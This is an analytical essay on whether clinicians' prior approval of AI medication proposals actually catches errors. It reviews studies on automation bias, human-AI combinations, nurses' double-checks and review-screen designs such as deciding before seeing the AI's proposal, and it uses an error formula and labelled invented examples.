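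Lyell and colleagues cite this experiment among attempts to counter automation bias that have had little success, which seems too harsh given what it found. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professionals in *Automation Bias*, using airline pilots on simulated flights in modern cockpits, imposing accountability had no significant effect on the pilots' performance. In an analysis the researchers carried out afterwards, pilots who said they already felt accountable did better. These may simply have been the more careful pilots, so the comparison doesn't show that an employer could create the same feeling in the others.

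*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a later experiment in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. This result supports Skitka and colleagues, although people have more reason to suspect an aid that is wrong at least one time in five than a renewal system that is wrong one time in 200.

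Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only these two student experiments on accountability in people who monitor automation, and notes that nobody knows how long the effect lasts. He also cites a review of research on human decisions in general, which found that accountability helps most when people know about it before they decide and don't know what the people they answer to want to hear. A doctor approving renewals usually knows what her employer wants. If it wants a short queue, making her answerable to it could lead her to accept more of the AI's decisions instead of checking them more carefully.

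Accountability can make people pay closer attention, but a signature alone is unlikely to. The students who improved knew that someone would soon ask them about the accuracy of their decisions. A doctor who signs 1,000 renewals a month may go a year without anyone asking about one.

### What this does to the case for approval

*The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) argues that health systems rely too heavily on human oversight to make AI safe. Because people make mistakes and don't reliably stay watchful, the paper calls for tools designed to support clinicians' attention. Toro-Tobon goes further, arguing that putting a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who are already short of time and attention.

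The experiments support the central claim that approval can't be the main protection against a bad system. Approval can still stop some errors, and those the doctor misses would also have reached the patient without it, unless the developer or regulator had accepted a worse system because a doctor was checking. The share of errors stopped varies widely with the task. The students found 22% of the unsafe drugs when the system gave no warning, while clinicians did not accept about 75% of the wrong heart diagnoses. If five renewals in 1,000 were wrong, a doctor would stop about one of them at the first rate and nearly four at the second.

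These two figures come from very different settings, so they can't serve as limits for renewals. But they suggest that a reviewer needs the source data, since the clinicians who rejected the wrong heart diagnoses had the original tracing. A doctor with the full hospital record has a fair chance of catching the apixaban error, but one with only the AI's summary has almost none, however conscientious she is. A law that requires her approval without giving her the record requires a check she can't perform.

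Prior approval is also weakest against omissions, because reviewers are bad at noticing what a machine has left out. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors in the NOHARM tests. Approval should do better against visible mistakes, such as a dose ten times too high, but conventional software can catch many of those more cheaply.

This undermines the argument from overconfidence more than its supporters usually admit. They are right that a system equally confident in all its proposals can't be trusted to choose which ones need checking. But the doctor reads the same confident proposals and also has to choose which to check closely. If a wrong proposal looks like the right ones, she has little more reason than the system to question it, unless she knows something about the patient that the system doesn't.

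The arguments from values and accountability don't depend on catching errors in the same way. Even if the AI's proposal was correct, a doctor adds something by talking to the woman about strokes and bleeds, or by being able to explain the decision to her afterwards. But both arguments require a doctor who has thought about the case. The habits that make a doctor miss a wrong renewal also make the doctor unlikely to ask what the patient wants when the proposal looks right.

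## Does a clinician with AI decide better than the AI alone?

A clinician who reviews AI proposals can correct the wrong ones, but she can also change right ones for the worse. Let e be the share of the AI's proposals that are wrong, d the share of those errors that she catches and corrects, and f the share of correct proposals that she turns into errors. After her review, the error rate is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

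The first term is the AI's errors that she misses, and the second is the errors she adds.

Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 renewals and 50 are wrong. If the clinician catches 40% of the errors, 30 remain. If she also wrongly changes 1% of the 950 correct proposals, she adds about 9.5 errors, and the error rate falls from 5% to 3.95%. Now suppose a better system gets only ten of 1,000 wrong. Rarer errors are harder to catch, so she might catch 20% of them, which leaves eight. If she still wrongly changes 1% of the correct proposals, she adds 9.9 errors, and the error rate rises from 1% to 1.79%.

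The clinician's review lowers the error rate only when e × d is greater than (1 − e) × f. To meet that condition, she must spoil fewer than about one in 48 correct proposals with the first system, and fewer than about one in 500 with the better one. Without being grossly careless, a doctor might halve the 78-year-old woman's apixaban dose because of her age, even though neither her weight nor her kidney function calls for it, and leave her less protected against a stroke.

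### Counting harm instead of errors

The formula counts every error equally. With the better system, the clinician prevents two errors per 1,000 proposals and adds 9.9. Her review still reduces total harm if the errors she prevents are, on average, more than five times as harmful as the ones she adds. For example, she might stop two renewals after a serious bleed and make ten needless changes that hurt nobody.

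Clinicians may also catch the worst errors more often than the trivial ones. If so, a single value of d understates their contribution. That depends on whether the worst errors also look odd. A renewal that ignores a hospital letter, for example, can be a serious error but look normal.

The formula also assumes that catching an error means fixing it, but a doctor who rightly rejects one dose may then choose another wrong one. And it assumes that each case has a right answer. If the woman fears a bleed more than a stroke and her doctor stops the drug for that reason, a grader following a guideline might count this as a spoiled proposal, even though she got what she wanted.

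### Who is better alone?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from medicine and many other fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, the AI alone, and the two together performed. The researchers put the results on a common scale, Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores.

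People with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Studies that compare assisted doctors only with unassisted doctors can therefore make the combination look successful even when the AI alone would have done better.

The average also conceals two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same set-up for different tasks:

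| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% right | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% right | 73% | 90% |

Out of 100 hotel reviews, the AI alone got 27 wrong and people working with the AI got 31 wrong, so people introduced four more errors than they corrected. In the bird task, they corrected 17 more errors than they introduced. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, but did not test this explanation.

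Prior approval resembles most of these experiments, because in more than 95% of the human-AI combinations a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. Many participants were students or online workers, and the experiments predate today's language models, so the exact figures may not apply to doctors. Still, the pattern suggests that as a model overtakes clinicians at a task, giving them the final say becomes more likely to make decisions less accurate.

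A 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, fits this pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 50 physicians worked through written cases using their usual reference sources, and one group also had GPT-4. Experts graded the answers without knowing which group they came from. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases.

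The trial did not test why the physicians gained so little. They may have asked GPT-4 poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. They were free to use it as they liked, while a doctor who must approve an AI's decisions in advance receives a finished proposal to accept or refuse. She might follow the AI more often than the physicians in the trial did, and so catch fewer errors but also reject fewer correct proposals.

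Choosing a treatment is closer to a medication decision than diagnosing a disease is. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about how to manage five written cases, with or without GPT-4. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, reports that physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 2.7 to 10.2. They also took about 119 seconds longer per case. Because the comparison is with physicians working without GPT-4, it doesn't show whether physicians using GPT-4 did better than GPT-4 alone.

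*Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six hospital pharmacists in Singapore found prescribing errors in complex written cases, with and without a report from the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The cases contained 91 errors, adapted from errors that the hospital's pharmacists had recorded. Pharmacists alone correctly identified 46% of the errors, the model alone 51%, and pharmacists with the model 61%. Of the errors that could cause serious harm, the model alone identified 52% and pharmacists with the model 66%.

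This is the most encouraging result for keeping a clinician involved, because the combination scored higher than either party alone. But the study had only six pharmacists, and the overall difference between the three arrangements was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so it may reflect which pharmacists took part. With the model's help, the pharmacists' accuracy on wrong doses also fell from 52% to 43%. Ong and colleagues compare this to cases in which inaccurate AI predictions misled radiologists. A hospital that looked only at the overall gain would miss this decline, which affects errors such as a wrong apixaban dose.

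The pharmacists were checking a doctor's prescriptions with the AI's help, rather than approving prescriptions the AI had written. They had about 12 minutes per case, far more than a doctor has for each renewal in a queue.

GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are several generations old, so their scores don't show how well current models perform. In the more recent NOHARM results, generalist physicians with AI assistance scored below leading models, which is consistent with the diagnosis trial.

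### Decisions about real patients

*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) studied 461 visits to Cedars-Sinai Connect, an American online urgent care clinic. Before each visit, an AI system from K Health asked the patient about 25 questions in a chat and read their medical record. It then suggested diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician saw the patient by video and made the decision. The system combines fixed rules with prediction models trained on medical records, and is not a language model.

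Physicians with at least ten years' experience later graded the AI's recommendations and the treating physicians' decisions. They rated 77.1% of the AI's recommendations as optimal and 2.8% as potentially harmful. For the treating physicians' decisions, the figures were 67.1% and 4.6%. The two got equal grades in about two-thirds of visits, while the AI got the higher grade in 20.8% and the physician in 11.3%.

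The published grades also give rough figures for the error formula. If we count "inadequate" and "potentially harmful" as errors, the AI was wrong in about 14% of visits. The physicians decided acceptably in about 61% of those visits, but wrongly in about 18% of the visits where the AI was right. Because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong, the final error rate was about 21%, higher than the AI's own.

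Physicians had to scroll down to see the AI's recommendations, and nobody knows how often they did, so these are not true values of d and f.

The grades provide no evidence that physicians catch the worst errors more often. The AI's recommendation was potentially harmful in the equivalent of about 13 visits, and in about eight of those the physician's decision was potentially harmful too. With so few cases, this could be chance, but we would expect it if the cases that are hard for the AI are also hard for physicians.

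Several features of the study favour the AI. K Health paid for it, and its employees took part in the grading. The graders knew which recommendations came from the AI. The researchers chose symptoms on which the system had already done well, and left out 133 visits in which it had withheld its recommendations because its assessment of the case's urgency was uncertain. More than half of the cases in which the AI and physician disagreed needed a third grader, so the ratings involved a good deal of judgement.

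Physicians lost points mainly for skipping tests, failing to send patients for in-person care and prescribing against guidelines, such as when some gave antibiotics for viral infections. The AI's lead was largest for urinary symptoms, where the graders preferred it in 40.8% of visits and the physician in 9.2%. For vaginal symptoms, neither had an advantage.

Physicians did better when they learned information the AI didn't have. Some patients told the doctor about a recent COVID-19 infection they hadn't mentioned in the chat, or contradicted what they had typed about being short of breath. Sometimes the video showed a different problem from the one described. The woman on apixaban might type "no" to a chatbot's question about bleeding, then mention on a call that her stools have been black. A doctor who heard that would catch the error, however persuasive the proposal was.

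### When the clinician decides first

At Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in Kenya, the AI checks the clinician's decisions instead of the clinician checking the AI's. The clinics rely on clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a supervised internship and then see patients on their own. They write their notes and plans as usual, and a tool called AI Consult, which used GPT-4o when it was studied, looks for mistakes. The clinician decides what to do about its advice. The AI never decided alone in the Kenyan studies, but they did follow real patients.

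*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined an early version from 2024, which gave advice only when the clinician clicked a button. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records and found potentially harmful advice in 115 of them, most often an inappropriate medicine. Clinicians rejected this advice in 48 of the 115 cases (42%) and adopted at least part of it in the other 67. The 42% is close to the 40% in the first invented example, although these clinicians had made their own plan before reading the AI's.

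The clinicians also failed to use much of the good advice. The reviewers found safety concerns in 547 of the original notes and judged that the AI's advice reduced a risk in 118 records. Records that became safer outnumbered those that incorporated something harmful, but the clinicians were not good at telling good advice from harmful advice. Follow-up found no patient injured by the harmful advice.

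Penda then redesigned the tool to run in the background. A yellow signal offers advice, while a red one interrupts the clinician, who must read it before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Physicians rated a sample of the notes without knowing which group they came from, and found 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool, or one fewer for about every 14 visits. These figures imply a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. The raters counted poor follow-up plans and missing advice to patients as treatment errors, as well as wrong drugs.

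When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up result. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o and selected the physicians who rated the notes. Sofi reports in *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* that two patients died whose deaths might have been prevented if clinicians had followed the alerts.

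OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) claims that model performance is no longer the limiting factor. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but a later trial at Penda gives the claim some support. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the AI tool (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). An expert panel examined 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and partly in 573. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716.

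At least 634 of those unjustified responses must have been to advice the panel considered safe and appropriate, since it rated only 82 of the 1,000 pieces of advice lower. Most were therefore probably failures to act on good advice. We can't get f directly from this, because ignoring an alert is different from changing a correct prescription. But it does show that a clinician's power to disregard the AI has a downside even when the AI only advises.

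The trial's main measure of how patients did was whether treatment failed within 14 days, for example because symptoms didn't resolve. It failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians didn't. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the plausible range was from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

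WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports this as a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR, the US public radio network that produced the story, that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The result also may not apply to richer countries. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* cautions that researchers still need to evaluate the tool where standards of care are already high.

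### Do written cases flatter the AI?

Only the Kenyan studies followed up patients. The others compared decisions with what experts would have done.

| Study | Cases | What the researchers measured | What only the clinician knew about the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Written | Expert ratings | Nothing |
| *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* | Written | Scores on an expert marking scheme | Nothing |
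| Ong and colleagues | Written | Agreement with an expert panel | Nothing |
| Zeltzer and colleagues | Real visits | Expert ratings | What happened in the video visit |
| Korom and colleagues | Real visits | Expert ratings; patients' reports by telephone | Whatever the notes left out |
| Agweyu and colleagues (trial) | Real visits | Treatment failure within 14 days; expert ratings | Whatever the notes left out |

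A defender of prior approval can object that written cases favor the AI because, like exam questions, they supply the relevant facts. They therefore test only the last part of a doctor's work. The woman's doctor might notice a large bruise on her arm or a hesitation when he asks about falls. A written case would mention the hesitation only if its author already knew it was important.

Expert ratings may also overstate the AI's performance, because graders tend to reward complete plans that follow guidelines, and software is good at producing those. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians with the tool had 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan, but the researchers found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use or in treatment failure. The tool, which reads notes, may have improved the notes more than the care, or the care may have improved but too few patients became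 seriously ill for the trial to detect it.

Mistakes also may not show up in patient outcomes. A child who gets unnecessary antibiotics for a cold will usually recover within 14 days, so the trial would record no treatment failure. Dismissing expert ratings altogether would also remove most of the evidence that clinicians improve on the AI, including the pharmacists' results in Singapore.

The objection is a good one for doctors who see their patients. It doesn't apply to a doctor who approves renewals from a queue, because she reads much the same text as the AI and can't see a bruise on the patient. She is like the physicians who were given written cases, who did no better than GPT-4 would have done alone.

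### Dividing the work

If clinicians improve some of the AI's decisions and worsen others, dividing the work may be better than giving them the final say on everything. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest giving the AI only the parts of a decision task that it clearly does better than people. In most of the experiments they reviewed, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two.

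In an invented example, an AI and a clinician each decide the same 1,000 renewals, of which 900 are routine and 100 involve a conflict between the patient's account and her records. The AI errs in 2% of the routine cases and 20% of the conflicting ones, while the clinician, who works up each case herself, errs in 4% and 8%.

| Arrangement | Errors in 900 routine cases | Errors in 100 conflicting cases | Total |
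|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides all | 18 | 20 | 38 |
| Clinician decides all | 36 | 8 | 44 |
| AI decides routine cases, clinician decides conflicting ones | 18 | 8 | 26 |

If the clinician instead reviewed all 1,000 of the AI's proposals, caught 40% of the errors and introduced errors into 1% of the correct proposals, about 32 errors would remain. Dividing the cases between her and the AI would leave fewer errors, and she would handle only 100.

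This advantage depends on sorting the cases correctly. If the system misclassified half of the conflicting cases as routine, the AI would decide those 50 and get ten wrong. The total number of errors would rise to 32, about the same as with prior approval. The online clinic in the study by Zeltzer and colleagues sorted cases in a similar way. When the system estimated that a patient's chance of needing an emergency department was in a middle range, it withheld its other recommendations and suggested that the physician consider a referral.

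There is little direct evidence that dividing the work between people and AI is better. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned them separate parts of a task in advance. On average in those three, the combination slightly outperformed the better of the two alone (g = 0.22), but the plausible range ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so it could also do worse.

A clinician and an AI system can also divide the work within a single case. The AI might ask the woman about bleeding, compare her medicine lists and look for an overdue kidney test, then leave the decision to her doctor. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford researcher who was not involved in the Kenyan trial, told NPR in the story on WEMU's site that AI might draft clinicians' notes or talk to patients itself, which could let clinicians see more people.

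But the parts of a consultation depend on one another. If the woman wrongly tells the AI that she has had no bleeding, and her doctor relies on that answer, the doctor's decision will rest on the same mistake. The physicians in the online clinic corrected some answers of this kind because they talked to the patients themselves. If the AI does the whole interview to save the doctor time, the doctor loses the best chance to learn something the AI doesn't know.

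## How can approval be made a real check?

Pfeiffer (2020) defines a check as a comparison of information from two or more sources. A nurse who compares a prescription with the label on a bag of chemotherapy is checking, but a doctor who compares the AI's proposal to renew apixaban with the AI's summary of the case is not, because both come from the same system. If the system never received the hospital's letter, its summary and its proposal will still agree.

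Clinics can redesign approval so that the doctor has a second source of information and a reason to use it. Every way of doing this takes time, and some have much better evidence than others.

### Google's test of a review screen

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built around prior approval. The system, g-AMIE ("guardrailed AMIE"), is a version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE that interviews a patient by text but may not give a diagnosis or recommend treatment. A second AI agent screens each reply for individual medical advice and revises it before the patient sees it. After the interview, g-AMIE writes a case note and drafts a message to the patient with a diagnosis and a plan. A physician later reads and edits both, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

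Actors played patients in 60 invented cases. Each actor played the same case three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to withhold advice. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them, and an independent panel rated the results.

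g-AMIE mostly kept to its restriction. Raters found no individual advice in 90% of its interviews and no definite advice in the rest. The panel gave favourable ratings to the overall result, including the reviewer's edits and decision, in 68.3% of g-AMIE's cases, compared with 35.0% for the physicians and 43.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study.

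However, based on the reported percentages, the reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in about four of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. The edits also tended to weaken its test recommendations, though they improved its follow-up plans. On these ratings, the system did well mainly because g-AMIE's drafts were good, and approval did more to make a person responsible for the result than to improve accuracy.

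That may be too harsh on the reviewers. Vedadi and colleagues had not trained them for the task, and the reviewers sometimes edited for billing or for the next clinician, which the panel may not have valued. They also reliably corrected details that g-AMIE had invented or gotten wrong, and the ratings may not have reflected those corrections. The clinicians in the comparison were doing an unfamiliar task too, so the study doesn't show that g-AMIE would outperform them in a clinic. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the work.

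### Recording a view before seeing the proposal

A doctor who reads the AI's proposal to "continue apixaban" before she has thought about the case may look only for reasons to agree. To prevent this, the software could hide the proposal until she has recorded her own decision.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two similar designs on 199 online workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers call the last three designs "cognitive forcing functions", features that interrupt quick, habitual decisions.

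| Design | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people who were forced to think succeeded more than three times as often as AI users who weren't, and their overall accuracy was no lower. But they still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so a 30-second wait might work as well as requiring an initial decision.

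Participants who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when its AI was wrong. A clinic that picks the review screen its doctors prefer could therefore make them less careful. Forcing also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't.

Choosing ingredients for a small payment is very different from prescribing. A trial with 70 US physicians tested the order of human and machine opinions more directly. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave the physicians written diagnostic cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other group answered first, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. The system also showed where the physician's and the AI's opinions agreed and disagreed.

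Physicians who answered before seeing the AI scored 75% at first and 82% after seeing it and revising. Those who saw the AI first scored 85%, and the difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance. For the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than the other group. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from either group.

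The two experiments tested different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the case for deciding first. Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in the AI's advice, which was usually good, so following it early helped. Buçinca and colleagues could look separately at the questions where the AI was wrong. Deciding first helps protect against bad advice, so its average benefit will probably shrink as the advice improves.

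The AI's answers can also shift toward the doctor's. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the AI had already seen the doctor's answers, but only 3% of the time when it went first. The AI had been instructed to disregard those answers. A renewal system should therefore produce and lock its proposal before the doctor types anything, because its agreement is little evidence that she is right if it has already seen her opinion.

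Deciding first also takes longer. After Everett and colleagues excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, physicians who answered first took 92 seconds longer per case. If renewals took the same extra time, a queue of 120 would take about three hours longer. A clinic could require doctors to decide first only for anticoagulants and other high-risk drugs, plus a small random sample of the rest. To keep her answer short, the doctor could choose "continue", "change", "stop" or "can't tell yet", and name the fact that matters most.

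### Showing the records and what is missing

Before building their screen, Vedadi and colleagues interviewed ten physicians, who all wanted to see the full conversation with the patient beside the AI's note. In one of the study's cases, the AI, g-AMIE, missed that a patient had pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Its reasoning followed from the note, so a reviewer could find the mistake only by going back to the conversation.

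Extra material also gives reviewers more to read. g-AMIE's notes were much longer than the clinicians' and took slightly longer to review, and physicians described editing as mentally demanding. They often deleted g-AMIE's justification for its diagnosis. A renewal screen might work better if it showed the few facts the decision depends on, each with its date and a link to the original document. Vedadi and colleagues did not compare reviewers with and without the transcript, so their study doesn't show how many errors the transcript helped to find.

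The screen should also show the doctor the system's limits, perhaps by displaying how uncertain the AI is. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 30 US pharmacists, who compared photographs of filled pill bottles with pictures of the correct pill. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles with AI help and 100 without. When the AI helped, half the pharmacists saw only whether features such as colour and shape matched, while the others also saw a chart of the probabilities behind its answer. The researchers lowered the AI's accuracy to 79% so that the pharmacists would meet enough errors.

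When the AI wrongly approved a bottle, pharmacists who saw the chart rejected it 83.3% of the time, compared with 76.7% for pharmacists who didn't see the chart. But each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, so each percentage is based on 30 decisions, and the difference between the groups is only two decisions. Across all the bottles, pharmacists without the chart were slightly more accurate, making the correct decision 94.2% of the time compared with 93.1%. The chart seems to have made some pharmacists doubt the AI when it was right.

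Showing an AI's uncertainty can do harm in other work too. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard, in which uncertain AI recommendations made the radiologists' performance worse. His proposed remedy, described in the same paper, is to show the AI's help only when the clinician is unsure and to let the AI read the cases where it is confident. That would require a well-calibrated system.

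For a renewal, a list of missing facts is probably more useful to the doctor than a figure such as "88% confident", because she knows where to look when she reads "no hospital records since January". The list could also include questions that the AI failed to ask. In the Google study, g-AMIE covered 64.2% of the warning signs that examiners had listed for each case. The list should leave out gaps that couldn't change the decision, so that doctors keep reading it.

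### What nurses' double-checks show

Hospitals have long required a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. This is probably the closest precedent for a doctor approving AI proposals, and its record is mixed.

Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, found that nurses on children's wards nearly always carried out required double-checks, but rarely did so independently. In a "primed" check, the first nurse tells the second what to expect. The researchers observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses, and doses given after a primed check had no fewer errors, and no less serious ones, than doses checked by a single nurse. A doctor who sees the AI's proposal before looking at the records is doing a primed check.

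*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on observation and interviews in children's units, calls this kind of checking "performative at best". Nurses lacked the time and colleagues to check more thoroughly, and some saw no point in a second check of a familiar medicine. One nurse said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

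Double-checking has helped in some studies. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that two nurses identified more errors than one in a simulated case. NursingCenter (2019), summarising a review of 13 studies, reports that double-checks were better at detecting a wrong vial. They also detected more errors in weight-based doses, but that difference was not significant. This pattern would make sense if a second person notices a visible mismatch more easily than a mistake in reasoning.

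Westbrook and colleagues also found that errors were fewer and less serious when nurses double-checked without being required to. These nurses may have been more careful anyway, so the finding doesn't show that hospitals should make all checks voluntary. But it fits the idea that people check better when they have a reason to doubt a particular dose.

Double-checking can take many hours for each error it prevents. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison in which nurses made 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking, a difference of 0.86. Westbrook and colleagues timed double-checks at 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours per 1,000. Together, these figures imply about 124 hours of checking for each error avoided. They come from different hospitals, so this is only a rough estimate,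 but it is a strong reason to reserve independent checks for drugs that can do serious harm.

A pharmacist could independently check the woman's renewal by comparing her pharmacy record with the medicine list in her hospital letter, without first reading the AI's reasons. Australian Pharmacist's *Double-checking does not always reduce medication errors* reports advice that pharmacists should keep doing independent double-checks until there is better evidence. But adding people can make each person feel less responsible and rely on the others. The doctor may assume that the pharmacist will notice a problem, while the pharmacist assumes that the doctor has read the letter.

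### Specific checks for high-risk drugs

An instruction to "double-check" leaves people to decide what to look at. In the simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff prepared an opioid and looked for planted errors. They completed a median of one of the seven items in the double-check. About half (48%) checked the dose, and fewer than 30% completed any other item. In other simulations, nurses detected more errors with step-by-step instructions than with general reminders.

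For apixaban, the screen could therefore require the doctor to look at the latest kidney result and the patient's weight, and confirm that they fit the dose. A box marked "kidney function checked" would be weaker, because she could tick it without looking. Software can check the age of the test more reliably than she can, and block approval if the test is older than the clinic allows. The doctor can then concentrate on questions that need judgement, such as whether a recent illness makes an older result misleading.

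Blocking approval can also hurt patients, since a patient with two days' tablets left may not get a blood test in time. The system should check for overdue tests several weeks before the tablets run out, and let the doctor authorise a short supply until the result arrives. As with drug alerts, a clinic should keep such requirements few, or doctors will click through them.

### Making rejection as easy as acceptance

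Google's screen let reviewers either send g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, or ask for a follow-up consultation. They accepted the message in 93.3% of cases. In interviews, reviewers said they had wanted more options, such as calling the patient, ordering tests or arranging emergency care. Vedadi and colleagues concede that the reviewers might have decided differently if they had had those options, so the high acceptance rate may be partly due to the limited choices.

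On a renewal screen, "accept", "change" and "hold and call the patient" could each take one click. After a hold, the software could book the call, notify the pharmacy and draft an order for a short supply, for the doctor to authorise if that is safe. This would remove much of the extra work now involved in refusing a proposal.

Making rejection easier might also lead doctors to reject more correct proposals. A clinic could reduce this by asking for a one-line reason for every decision, including acceptance. None of these trials compared an easy rejection with a difficult one, so the argument for easier rejection rests on the general finding that people avoid effort. A clinic can easily test it by giving two groups of doctors different screens and comparing their decisions.

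### Limiting cases per hour

A doctor can't compare two sources if she has only enough time to read one. None of the trials above tested a limit on cases per hour, but a clinic could find a suitable one by measuring how many errors its doctors catch at different speeds. Suppose five in 1,000 proposals are wrong and the clinic gets these results, which are invented:

| Cases per hour | Errors caught | Doctor's time per 1,000 cases | Errors stopped per 1,000 cases |
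|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 25% | 17 hours | 1.25 |
| 20 | 55% | 50 hours | 2.75 |
| 12 | 60% | 83 hours | 3 |

Slowing review from 60 cases an hour to 20 would take 33 more hours and stop 1.5 more errors, or about 22 hours per error. Slowing it again to 12 would take another 33 hours and stop only 0.25 more errors, or about 133 hours per error. With these figures, 20 cases an hour would be a sensible limit unless the remaining errors were very dangerous.

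The same hourly limit on approvals for every drug would waste time, because low-risk renewals need less review. In an hour, a doctor could review six anticoagulant renewals at five minutes each and 30 low-risk ones at one minute each. A limit also doesn't guarantee careful review, since a doctor limited to 20 cases an hour could approve them all in ten minutes and spend the rest of the hour on other work.

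Without more doctors, a limit makes the queue longer. The clinic would at least have to sort the queue by how soon each patient runs out of medication and how dangerous a gap in treatment would be, so that the woman on apixaban doesn't wait behind someone with a month's supply of a cholesterol drug.

### Measuring whether approval works

Clinics and companies can easily count how often doctors agree with the AI, and Utah's pilot reports such rates. But the number says little about whether the doctors are checking. Suppose five of 1,000 proposals are wrong. A doctor who approves everything unread agrees 100% of the time. One who rejects exactly the five wrong proposals agrees 99.5% of the time, and so does one who rejects five correct proposals and lets every wrong one through. In the notation of the error formula, the agreement rate is

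1 − ed − (1 − e)f

with e for the AI's error rate, d for the doctor's catch rate and f for the share of correct proposals that she rejects or changes. When e is small, the rate stays high whatever d is.

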